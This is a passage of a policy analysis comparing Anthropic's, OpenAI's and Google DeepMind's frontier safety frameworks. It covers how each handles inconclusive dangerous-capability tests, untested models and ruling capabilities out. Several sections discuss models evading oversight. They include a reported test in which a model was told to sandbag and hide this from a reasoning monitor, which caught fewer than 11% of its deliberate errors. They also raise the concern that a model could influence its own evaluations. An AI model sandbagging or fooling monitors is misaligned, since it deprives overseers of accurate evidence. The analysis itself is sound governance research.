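Version 3.1 introduced TCLs, which cover "significant" harm, a less serious category than the "severe" harm covered by the CCLs. An April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the new levels would help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. So far there are two TCLs, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, but none for cyberattack or harmful manipulation.

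A TCL is a capability threshold in its own right, while an alert means that a model may be near a CCL. An alert leads to a response plan, but the framework does not specify what that plan must contain. When a model reaches a TCL, the company must put safeguards in place and assess the remaining risk, and it must find that risk acceptable before general release. Only models that reach a CCL also need a safety case.

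For weapons, a model that Google DeepMind is sure has reached the TCL gets targeted safeguards and a review before release, even if the company can't tell whether it has reached the CCL. Under version 3.0, the same model had no guaranteed protection beyond the company's ordinary measures and whatever its response plan contained. But the new protections aren't guaranteed when the company can't tell whether a model has reached the TCL. Google DeepMind defines alerts only for CCLs, so it promises no warning buffer before the TCL.

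The line between the two weapons levels is also hard to draw. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, is generally positive about the TCLs but points out that the weapons TCL and CCL differ only in the scale of harm. Both concern help for people with low to medium resources, and the company does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Two teams could therefore agree on what a model can do and still place it at different levels.

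Google DeepMind treats doubt differently in the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Doubt is part of the definition, as in Anthropic's threshold for sabotage that is "plausible", so the company doesn't need to show that the model could succeed.

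The wording dates from version 2.0, where it defined the lower of the two deceptive alignment CCLs. In version 3.0 the company called its approach to this risk "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting the risk. Moving the wording to a TCL reduced the harm it is meant to represent from severe to significant, but gave it more practical effect. A model at this level now needs periodic assessments, which cover risky uses inside the company, and further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

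Although doubt about a model's abilities counts against it, the company can still clear the model without further deployment safeguards if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the threshold's definition as vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show whether a model meets it. The vagueness matters less here than in most thresholds, because if the company can't tell whether a model has reached the level, it should treat the model as if it has. But without a stated standard for ruling out the danger, the company could clear a model on thin evidence.

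Version 3.1 was the latest on Google DeepMind's list of frameworks and appears to have remained the latest as of early December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, contains separate CCL and TCL assessments for weapons and for loss of control, consistent with that version.

The main threshold for AI research has moved in the opposite direction from the one for stealth. In February 2025, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, but since September 2025 the wording has been only "has been used". On a literal reading, a new model that could double the pace of research is below this CCL until people have used it and progress has sped up. A higher CCL is based on what a model can do, but it requires the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities.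 The Argon report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of the work. That finding is direct evidence about whether acceleration has already happened, but much weaker evidence about what the model could do if Google's researchers relied on it more heavily.

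## One inconclusive result under the three frameworks

Suppose the developer with the mixed biological results has a model that gets almost every question right on the standard tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer measure how much more it knows. Experts who have read the model's laboratory advice disagree about whether a beginner could use it. In a small trial, novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and those using the model score 1.6 times as high as a control group with the internet but no AI tools. The 95% interval for that ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.9 to 2.9, so the model might not help novices at all or might nearly triple their scores. The developer wants to release the model with its ordinary safeguards.

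None of the three frameworks specifies how large the ratio has to be. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly" help people with basic training, and OpenAI's is one that gives "meaningful" assistance. If the trial is the only evidence and the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve, there is about a 94% chance that the model helps novices at all, a 23% chance that it at least doubles their scores and a 2% chance that it at least triples them. In the earlier worked example, safeguards were worth adding when the chance that a model met the threshold was above 1%, so this model would need them even if the threshold were a tripling.

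### What each company would have to do next

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, this model moves to ASL-3. Anthropic needed strong evidence that a model lacked the necessary skills, and none of the three results provides it. The knowledge scores suggest that the model has one of those skills, the experts are divided, and the trial's best estimate is that the model helps. The company could argue that "significantly" means at least a tripling, and that a tripling is unlikely on these figures. But it had to satisfy all four parts of the required showing, and would still fail the one on evaluations. The policy required the move if Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", even if everyone involved thought the model was probably safe.

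If a model was barely below the threshold, a footnote allowed but did not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

Under version 3.4 the model would probably get similar protections, but not because of the trial. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which block weapons-related exchanges. To make an exception for this model, it would have to report the change and make a strong attempt to avoid significantly increasing the risk. If it judges that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must also publish a risk analysis when it releases the model. But a plan to "maintain or improve" protections depends on already having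 them, so a developer that copied version 3.4 but had only ordinary safeguards would have little obligation under it to build better ones on this evidence.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), doubt can bring a model into the process but does not settle the outcome. The framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. The invented model easily meets that condition. Its knowledge scores would also exceed any sensible indicative threshold, so the Safety Advisory Group would want a deep dive. But a deep dive consists of expert reviews and laboratory studies, and the company already has some of each.

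The group could ask for a larger trial. With four times as many participants and the same ratio of 1.6, the interval would narrow to about 1.2 to 2.1. OpenAI would then know that the model helps novices, but not whether it doubles their scores, and the group would still have to decide whether the help was "meaningful". The framework has no rule for which way to decide if the group can't tell. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders could at least see how it had resolved the doubt.

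Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), these results would probably trigger an alert. The company would then need a response plan but could choose its contents. It would struggle to justify raising the alert threshold, because a model with these results is hard to describe as "distant" from the CCL.

Whether the company must do anything more depends on how it interprets its definitions. A model reaches the weapons CCL if its uplift results in additional "expected harm" at a severe scale. Taken literally, expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so a 23% chance of a doubling adds to it even if the doubling is unproven. The weapons TCL refers to a "material risk" of less destructive attacks, which a model that very probably helps novices could create. On this reading, the model has reached at least the TCL, and the company must apply targeted safeguards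 and review the remaining risk before general release.

However, Google DeepMind uses both phrases to describe how much harm a model adds, and gives no sign of intending them as rules for handling doubt. An assessor who waits for a statistically significant result could report that nothing indicates the model has reached either level. The framework doesn't say which assessor is right.

### The versions compared

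The table compares every published version of the three frameworks, and OpenAI's companion document for Californian and European law, on the five parts of a default-to-higher-tier clause. The last column gives the evidence that would return a model to the lower tier.

| Version | Trigger | Required showing | Who decides | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (Sept 2023) | A warning-sign test goes off | The model is not close to the next level | The company | Training pauses unless the next level's containment is ready | Confirmation that the model is safe |
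| Anthropic 2.0–2.2 (Oct 2024–May 2025) | No successful case for the lower tier | Threat mapping, tests, elicitation and a forecast | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required safeguards at ASL-3 and a check against higher thresholds | Implied: a later successful case |
| Anthropic 3.0–3.4 (Feb–July 2026) | None for weapons; "plausible" sabotage | None for the lower tier | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 as a standing plan for known weapons; Risk Reports | No stated standard |
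| OpenAI Beta (Dec 2023) | None for doubt, though forecasts count | A grade of medium or below, with safeguards, before release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No rule for doubt | None |
| OpenAI 2 (Apr 2025) | A score above an indicative threshold | None fixed | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Possible deep dive | None |
| OpenAI companion document (May 2026) | Inability to rule out, as an example | "Appropriate safety margins" | OpenAI, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Treatment as past the threshold, as an example | None |
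| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Alert threshold | None fixed | The company | A hold or extra protocols | More precise tests |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (Feb 2025) | Alert threshold; failure of both safety arguments on deceptive alignment | Only for deceptive alignment | Internal governance body | Response plan, perhaps with a hold; "deemed" past the higher CCL for deceptive alignment | Further assessments |
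| Google DeepMind 3.0 (Sept 2025) | Alert threshold | None fixed | Internal governance body | Response plan | Further assessments |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Alert threshold; "cannot rule out" for stealth | None fixed | Internal governance body | Response plan; periodic assessments for stealth | A higher alert threshold if the model is distant |

### Ruling in and ruling out, 2023 to 2025

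Between 2023 and 2025, only Anthropic's framework moved from ruling capabilities in to ruling them out. In October 2024, the company replaced a rule that depended on a positive test result with one that depended on a successful case for the lower tier.

OpenAI adopted reports similar to Anthropic's, but without the burden of proof. In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI wrote that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. But Anthropic had to argue in its Capability Report that the threshold was far enough away, whereas OpenAI compiles results in its Capabilities Reports for the Safety Advisory Group to interpret.

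Press coverage of version 2 focused on a different change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps. The two versions differ less than this suggests, because the Beta's limit applied to a model's grade with its safeguards on. A dangerous model with good enough safeguards could pass under either version.

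Google DeepMind moved slightly in the opposite direction when it made the hold after an alert optional. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) omits the clause on deceptive alignment, which lasted less than eight months and was the company's one clear example of ruling out in this period.

All three companies moved from fixed tests towards judgement. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessing risks holistically and explicitly determining whether they were acceptable. But assessors still need to know what to do when they can't reach a conclusion, and only Anthropic specified this.

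In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the most detailed published comparison, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements, which do not include the treatment of inconclusive results. METR used the versions in force in December 2025, when Anthropic still had its default. It found all nine elements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their policies get the same marks even though they would handle the invented model differently.

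METR also reads the policies more generously in places. Its summary says they prescribe safeguards when models "approach" a threshold, but OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards at that stage, and Google DeepMind leaves what happens to its response plan. METR says Google DeepMind sets conditions for halting deployment and development, presumably because the company's rules require adequate safeguards at a CCL. Those rules don't clearly cover a model that only might have reached one.

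METR also notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers. A numerical cut-off on the knowledge tests would have put the invented model in the higher tier immediately. Such cut-offs would leave far fewer models undetermined, but they would rely on tests that provide little evidence about whether a novice could do the work.

### Statements about particular models

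The claim of a general shift is more plausible as a description of what companies say when they classify models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have announced higher safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities they could not rule out. Anthropic was applying a rule the first time it did this, while OpenAI attributed its decisions to "an abundance of caution". If the invented model were OpenAI's, it would probably get High safeguards, judging by the company's record, but OpenAI's framework would not require them.

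Outsiders often have to rely on such statements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that version 2 contains almost nothing about the evaluations, and judged them from OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. A system card records how the company handled one model, but doesn't bind the company when the next model produces similar results.

A statement can also sound less cautious than the policy behind it. In February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 2.2 required a stronger case, that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic may well have made that case, but the wording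 of its announcement would also fit a framework with no default to the higher tier.

### The 2026 revisions

For weapons and other misuse, the 2026 revisions reverse the earlier trend in the texts, because Anthropic dropped the only general default. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He correctly pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A default in a voluntary policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to. But while the clause was in force, Anthropic couldn't release the invented model under ASL-2 without breaking its policy or publicly changing it.

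Google DeepMind's revision is harder to classify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the new version is an improvement overall but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The invented model is more likely to get some safeguards than under version 3.0, because it may have reached the weapons TCL, but the company still decides how to interpret the trial.

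The definitions of loss-of-control thresholds have also moved towards requiring developers to rule out a risk, as in Anthropic's threshold for "plausible" sabotage and Google DeepMind's stealth TCL. OpenAI's companion document uses similar language, describing a model in the highest loss-of-control tier as stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably "detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. OpenAI's version is the weakest of the three, since the model must also outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and the company calls most of these tiers exploratory.

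Companies may find it easier to include uncertainty in these definitions because a model that can deceive its testers weakens the evidence that would show it is below the threshold. The same wording would work for biological weapons. If a threshold covered any model for which the company "cannot rule out" significant help to novices, the invented model would fall in the higher tier without a separate default clause.

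## Models that are not fully tested

A default-to-higher-tier clause applies when testing leaves a developer in doubt, but every framework has an earlier rule that decides whether a model needs full testing. A model that is exempt under that rule usually keeps the previous model's safeguards. This was true even under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which put every model that failed a full assessment in the higher tier.

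### Which models need a full assessment

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment based on automated tests. A model needed the comprehensive assessment, which led to the required showing, if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment. For any other model, "no further testing is necessary".

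Anthropic measured both changes from the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment, not from the last release. Suppose it fully assessed a model at 100 units of effective compute and then built models at 200 and 400. Each new model has twice the effective compute of the one before, but the second has four times that of the last assessed model, so it needs a new assessment. The six-month rule also covered existing models, so a model already in use could need retesting because people had found better ways to use it.

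The two conditions applied separately, however, so a model could gain 3.9-fold in effective compute and benefit from five months of better tools and fine-tuning without meeting either. If those five months were worth another threefold gain, the combined improvement would be nearly twelvefold. Anthropic also planned to measure effective compute as a weighted average over subjects such as coding and science, so a sudden improvement in one narrow laboratory skill might barely change the average.

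For AI research, Anthropic had a second condition for full testing. It would begin testing a model for the full threshold only when the model reached a checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. If a model fell short of that checkpoint, Anthropic considered it enough to show this. For cyberattacks, where it had no threshold, it allowed itself to test after deployment.

OpenAI uses judgement instead of a numerical threshold to decide which models to test. As written, its "plausible chance" condition is easy to meet, and it covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. When deciding whether to test incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), the company looks for "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but those tests are among the best ways to discover such an increase. In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group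 decides whether the framework covers the model.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company believes this gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff judge the gain from factors such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. A version with meaningful new capabilities can therefore skip the full assessment if the company believes its earlier reasoning still holds.

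Anthropic's current policy has no numerical gate.

| Framework | What triggers a closer examination | Point of comparison | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, six months of other improvements, or an order from the Responsible Scaling Officer | The last fully assessed model | No further testing |
| Anthropic 3.4 | A judgement that a public model is significantly more capable, or that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | All models whose risks the company has publicly analysed | Public models wait for the next Risk Report |
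| OpenAI 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report addresses | None fixed | Derivatives of models below High ordinarily need no new safety measures |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | A first external release, or a later gain that could undermine the earlier reasoning | The last assessed checkpoint | The earlier decision stands |

In version 3.4, the closer examination is a published analysis of the model's risks. Anthropic does not define "significantly more capable", so outsiders can't check whether a model meets this condition, whereas they could in principle check for a fourfold gain.

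### How a model inherits its tier

OpenAI comes closest to stating the rule of inheritance outright. In a footnote, it exempts distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model it has found to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If there is doubt about such a version, it therefore stays in the lower tier, and OpenAI does not have to look for a reason for concern until someone raises one.

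Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was less clear. Its glossary required ASL-3 for a model that the company could not certify as suitable for ASL-2, and an untested model has no certificate of its own. The better reading is that a model below the gate relied on its predecessor's certificate. Otherwise, every small update would have moved to ASL-3 until Anthropic had assessed it in full, and the gate would have had no purpose.

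There is a reasonable case for not fully testing every model. If the required forecast of later improvement was sound, the original assessment already covered the modest improvements that followed, and repeating it for each one would have wasted the time of the few people able to do it well. Some changes also carry little risk. For example, compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware is unlikely to increase its knowledge of virology.

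The argument depends on the margin left by the first assessment. In the earlier worked example, a clean result from the better test left a 0.7% chance that a model was past the threshold, and safeguards became worthwhile at 1%. If fine-tuning raises that chance by half a percentage point, to 1.2%, the new version should be in the higher tier. Under an inheritance rule, it stays in the lower tier because no test result has changed and nobody has found anything alarming. Anthropic's informal forecasts were a weak protection against this.

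Inheritance is much safer when the predecessor is already in the higher tier, because the new version then keeps the stronger safeguards by the same reasoning. In a related comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company tested the model and concluded that it did not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. That conclusion draws on what Anthropic had already learned about the other model. Such a comparison is reassuring only if the two models have similar users and safeguards, and it does not show that the older model was below the next threshold up.

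A developer could avoid fully testing every new version, and still remove most of the danger, by letting a version keep its predecessor's lower tier only while its measured gain stayed within the margin that the last full assessment had allowed for. A version that exceeded the margin would move to the higher tier until someone tested it. Version 2.2 included the measurement and a time limit, but a model that exceeded them only became due for testing and did not move to the higher tier.

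### Models in use before their tests finish

Suppose the developer of the biological model finishes training a successor on a Monday. On Tuesday its engineers give the new model access to the company's systems and start using it to write code. The biological tests will take four weeks. The public can't reach the model, but a thief could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, and the model could do damage if it pursued goals of its own.

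If the successor had crossed the fourfold threshold, version 2.2 would have required a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic would "ideally" conclude within about a month. The policy did not state which tier applied during that month. Its deployment standards covered employees as well as customers, so its rules on outcomes, taken literally, would have barred engineers from using an unassessed model under ASL-2. The rules would also have barred Anthropic from storing the model to test it, so Anthropic can't have meant them quite literally. The successor would most likely have stayed at its predecessor's tier for the month.

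OpenAI's rule is firmer for some internal models. Its framework covers agents that the company deploys only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment. The coding model would probably qualify. The company still has to decide whether the advance is substantial and whether letting engineers try out a new model counts as deployment.

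Google DeepMind's framework leaves the widest gap. The company assesses models at various points in development "as appropriate", but the only fixed deadline is the first external deployment. The framework requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a threshold for AI research or the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. But the company normally has to assess a model to know that it has reached one of these levels, and it may not have assessed a model that is only in internal use. The company considers its ordinary controls on staff, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient for misuse.

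The exemption for low-risk external releases handles the same uncertainty better, because it requires the company to treat an unassessed model as dangerous. Under the same rule for internal use, the engineers could start on Tuesday if the company's security and monitoring were good enough for a dangerous model, and would have to wait otherwise.

Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, and the 30 days do not start when staff begin using the model. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must, at a minimum, cover any internal model that it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Biological and chemical risks do not trigger either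 rule for internal models, presumably because employees are a small and vetted group.

Anthropic's use of an unreleased model became a concrete example of this issue in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that its staff used heavily, along with Mythos 5, for work such as coding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

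Anthropic covered Model 2 in its August Risk Report, which also describes a review process that precedes internal deployment, so this isn't a case of a company skipping its tests. But a requirement to assess models before external release would never have applied to Model 2, however heavily the company relied on it. Outsiders also have little information about the model beyond the company's account. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal tasks, or might be too capable or dangerous to release. It also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of Anthropic's report.

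### Tests that a company runs badly

A model can also undergo every required test and still be poorly tested. Anthropic published an example in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under version 1.0 of its policy and listed four ways it had not fully met the policy's exact requirements.

Two issues were minor. Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation. It also replaced the provisional tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test. Both decisions seem reasonable.

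The other two gaps mattered more because they affected what a clean result meant. The tests left out some elicitation techniques, and one set was not designed to establish the buffer. One missing technique was "best-of-N", in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker who can recognise a working answer would keep trying. Anthropic had disclosed these gaps in its internal Capability Report. For the buffer, it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions.

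Anthropic responded by changing its procedures but announced no change to any model's tier. It began tracking gaps in elicitation systematically and promised to clarify ambiguities in advance. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality work. This was a reasonable response to a real problem, but it also doubled the time Anthropic could rely on an old result.

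Under version 1.0, Anthropic had no duty to make one without a warning from a test. The same flaws would have counted against a model under version 2.0, which took effect that month, because the required showing included adequate elicitation. The new clause was an improvement in that respect, but it helped only if someone noticed the flaws before the decision, and Anthropic identified these in a review of the past year.

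If nobody noticed that a weak assessment had wrongly cleared a model, the gate prolonged the mistake. The assessment started a new six-month period and a new fourfold allowance, and later versions inherited a tier that the first model should never have had.

Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review should catch a late test but is less likely to catch a weak one, because it covers procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes.

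### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders usually learn what a company tested from the model card or system card it publishes. In 2025, two releases led to disputes because the card was late or absent.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said it had run safety tests before the release. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. The company maintained that it was meeting them.

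The three-week delay in publishing the results doesn't show that the tests were late, but during that time nobody outside the company could tell whether it had ruled out the higher tier for the model or had not finished assessing it. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind would have to assess such a model before its first external deployment, even if the model were labeled "experimental". A release could still qualify as low-risk if the company judged the remaining risk acceptable under the worst-case assumption. The rule sets a deadline for the assessment but not for publishing the results.

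OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate one. The next day, the company published version 2of its Preparedness Framework, in which it promises to release test results and its reasoning for "major deployments" but does not define the term. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 added no serious risk, since the company already had stronger reasoning models. But by judging that a model is not at the frontier, a company can exempt it from full testing and also excuse itself from publishing the evidence for the exemption.

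Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports create a different kind of delay, because a new model may go months without being covered. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, about a month before publication, which thezvi thought was a long gap given the pace of development. Anthropic then had up to six months to publish the next report. If it released a model on 16 July and judged it not significantly more capable than its predecessors, the model might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February 2027, seven months later. Until then, the model's system card would be the main public evidence about it.

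## What evidence rules a capability out

To rule a capability out, a developer has to show that its model lacks it, which no test shows directly. Testers instead see the model fail a task and argue that a model past the capability threshold would have succeeded. That argument doesn't hold if a model past the threshold could also fail the task, or if the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance.

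### Failure on an easier task

The simplest method uses a proxy task that is easier than the dangerous work but necessary for it. A model that can't debug a small program can't run a research project that involves debugging many of them. Anthropic set a conservative cut-off for one such test of research skills. It was confident that models scoring below the cut-off had not reached the capability threshold, and it examined those scoring higher more closely.

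Failing a proxy task supports ruling out a capability only if the elicitation was strong. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are past a threshold. With strong elicitation, 1 of those 100 fails the proxy task, along with 450 of the 900 models below the threshold. A model that fails then has a 1 in 451 chance of being past the threshold, or 0.2%, which is below the 1% limit in the earlier worked example. With a poor scaffold, perhaps 20 of the models past the threshold fail, along with 540 of those below it. A model that fails now has a 20 in 560 chance of being past the threshold, or 3.6%, so the developer can't rule the capability out.

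If the task has become so easy that all 1,000 models pass, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, where it was before the test. Testers call such a test saturated. It no longer supports the case for the lower tier, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous either.

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which gives a conservative upper limit. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the indicative threshold of 80%.

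A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, so its failures are weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. To check whether it would notice a model failing on purpose, OpenAI told the model Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms by choice, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

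### Uplift trials, expert testers and earlier models

Uplift trials test the capability described in a misuse threshold more directly than proxy tasks do, but their results still depend on the conditions of the trial. In a virology trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6, experts using the model wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Experts using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, but they had worked for four days rather than three, so the higher average may not mean that the newer model was less helpful. Anthropic's cut-off for ruling the capability out was 1.8 failures, and 6.6 was far enough above it to be reassuring despite the shorter trial. An average of 2 would also have been above the cut-off, but so close that an extra day of work might have changed the conclusion.

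Expert red-teamers, who try to get dangerous help out of a model, can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed test can't do. A clear success can be enough to show that the model has a capability, but a failure shows only that those experts couldn't elicit it in the time they had. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, had one week with Opus 4.6.

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one that it has already cleared. This measures the change, so it is only as reliable as the evidence used to clear the older model. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. On a set of unusual biology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.488, Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.603. Each increase looks modest, but biology PhDs had scored only 0.14 on a subset of the questions. Anthropic did not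 treat this test as strong evidence for ruling a capability out.

Staff surveys draw on the experience of people who use a model for real work, including long and poorly defined tasks that no benchmark covers. But they measure opinions, and the answers depend on whom the company asks and how it words the question. These weaknesses mattered when Anthropic had to decide whether its models could automate AI research.

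### How Anthropic cleared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its AI research thresholds by showing that the model fell short of the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, required the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Such a researcher manages projects that last for weeks, so a model that couldn't reliably complete software tasks lasting a few hours clearly couldn't do the job.

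Anthropic tested for this checkpoint with 45 real software problems, each of which it estimated would take an engineer more than an hour. A model had to solve more than half of them on average. Opus 4.5 solved 21 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 in February 2026. Anthropic could have argued from this test alone that neither model had reached the checkpoint, but it tested both for the full threshold, and by February it reported that it had met all the checkpoint's requirements. This was sensible, because falling one or two problems short is too little evidence that a model can't do a whole job.

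The harder tests no longer gave much reassurance either.

| Test | Cut-off for ruling out | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best attempt) | 100-fold | 252-fold | 190-fold, or 427-fold with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 16.5-fold | 34-fold |
| Writing a compiler (complex test cases) | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
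| Small research projects (weighted score) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" its cut-offs. Three months later, it considered most of the automated tests saturated and planned to drop them. But both models fell well short on the compiler task's complex test cases, which Anthropic estimated would take a person 40 hours to pass. That one remaining failure is a weak basis for ruling out a broad ability, particularly when a new scaffold could more than double the same model's result on another task.

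Anthropic's testing process also had a problem, because staff under time pressure used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software and analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic supplemented the tests with a survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would support ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None thought the model had reached the threshold, and the median estimate was a twofold boost. Two participants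 called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, though with significant caveats.

The survey was the main evidence for Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic asked 16 people from a wider range of roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said such a replacement was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

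Anthropic had a good reason for the follow-up, since some of the five gave answers that seemed inconsistent. But it described no similar check on the other eleven, some of whom might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. Checking just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. The wording of the question is a more serious weakness. Someone who saw a 40% chance of a drop-in replacement within three months should have answered no, so even a unanimous no doesn't show that the chance was small.

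The uncorrected answers would still have met the standard Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, because five out of 16 is fewer than half and the median productivity estimate was again a doubling. This mostly shows how lenient that standard was. Anthropic could have counted the earlier survey as evidence for ruling the threshold out even if eight of the 18 people surveyed had said the model could do the whole job.

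The model's failures at real work gave Anthropic better evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, in internal use, had failed a significant number of research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Because the threshold required full automation, a lasting failure at one essential part of the job would keep a model below it. However, several survey participants thought the model already had the "raw power" for the work and mainly lacked context, tools and scaffolding. If they were right, better elicitation might have removed some of the failures.

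Opus 4.6 probably couldn't have replaced a junior researcher in February 2026. But version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and the company wrote that it was in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. Anthropic also considered it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It is hard to see how a developer can show that a margin is sufficient without knowing what it is. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse.

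### The sabotage risk report

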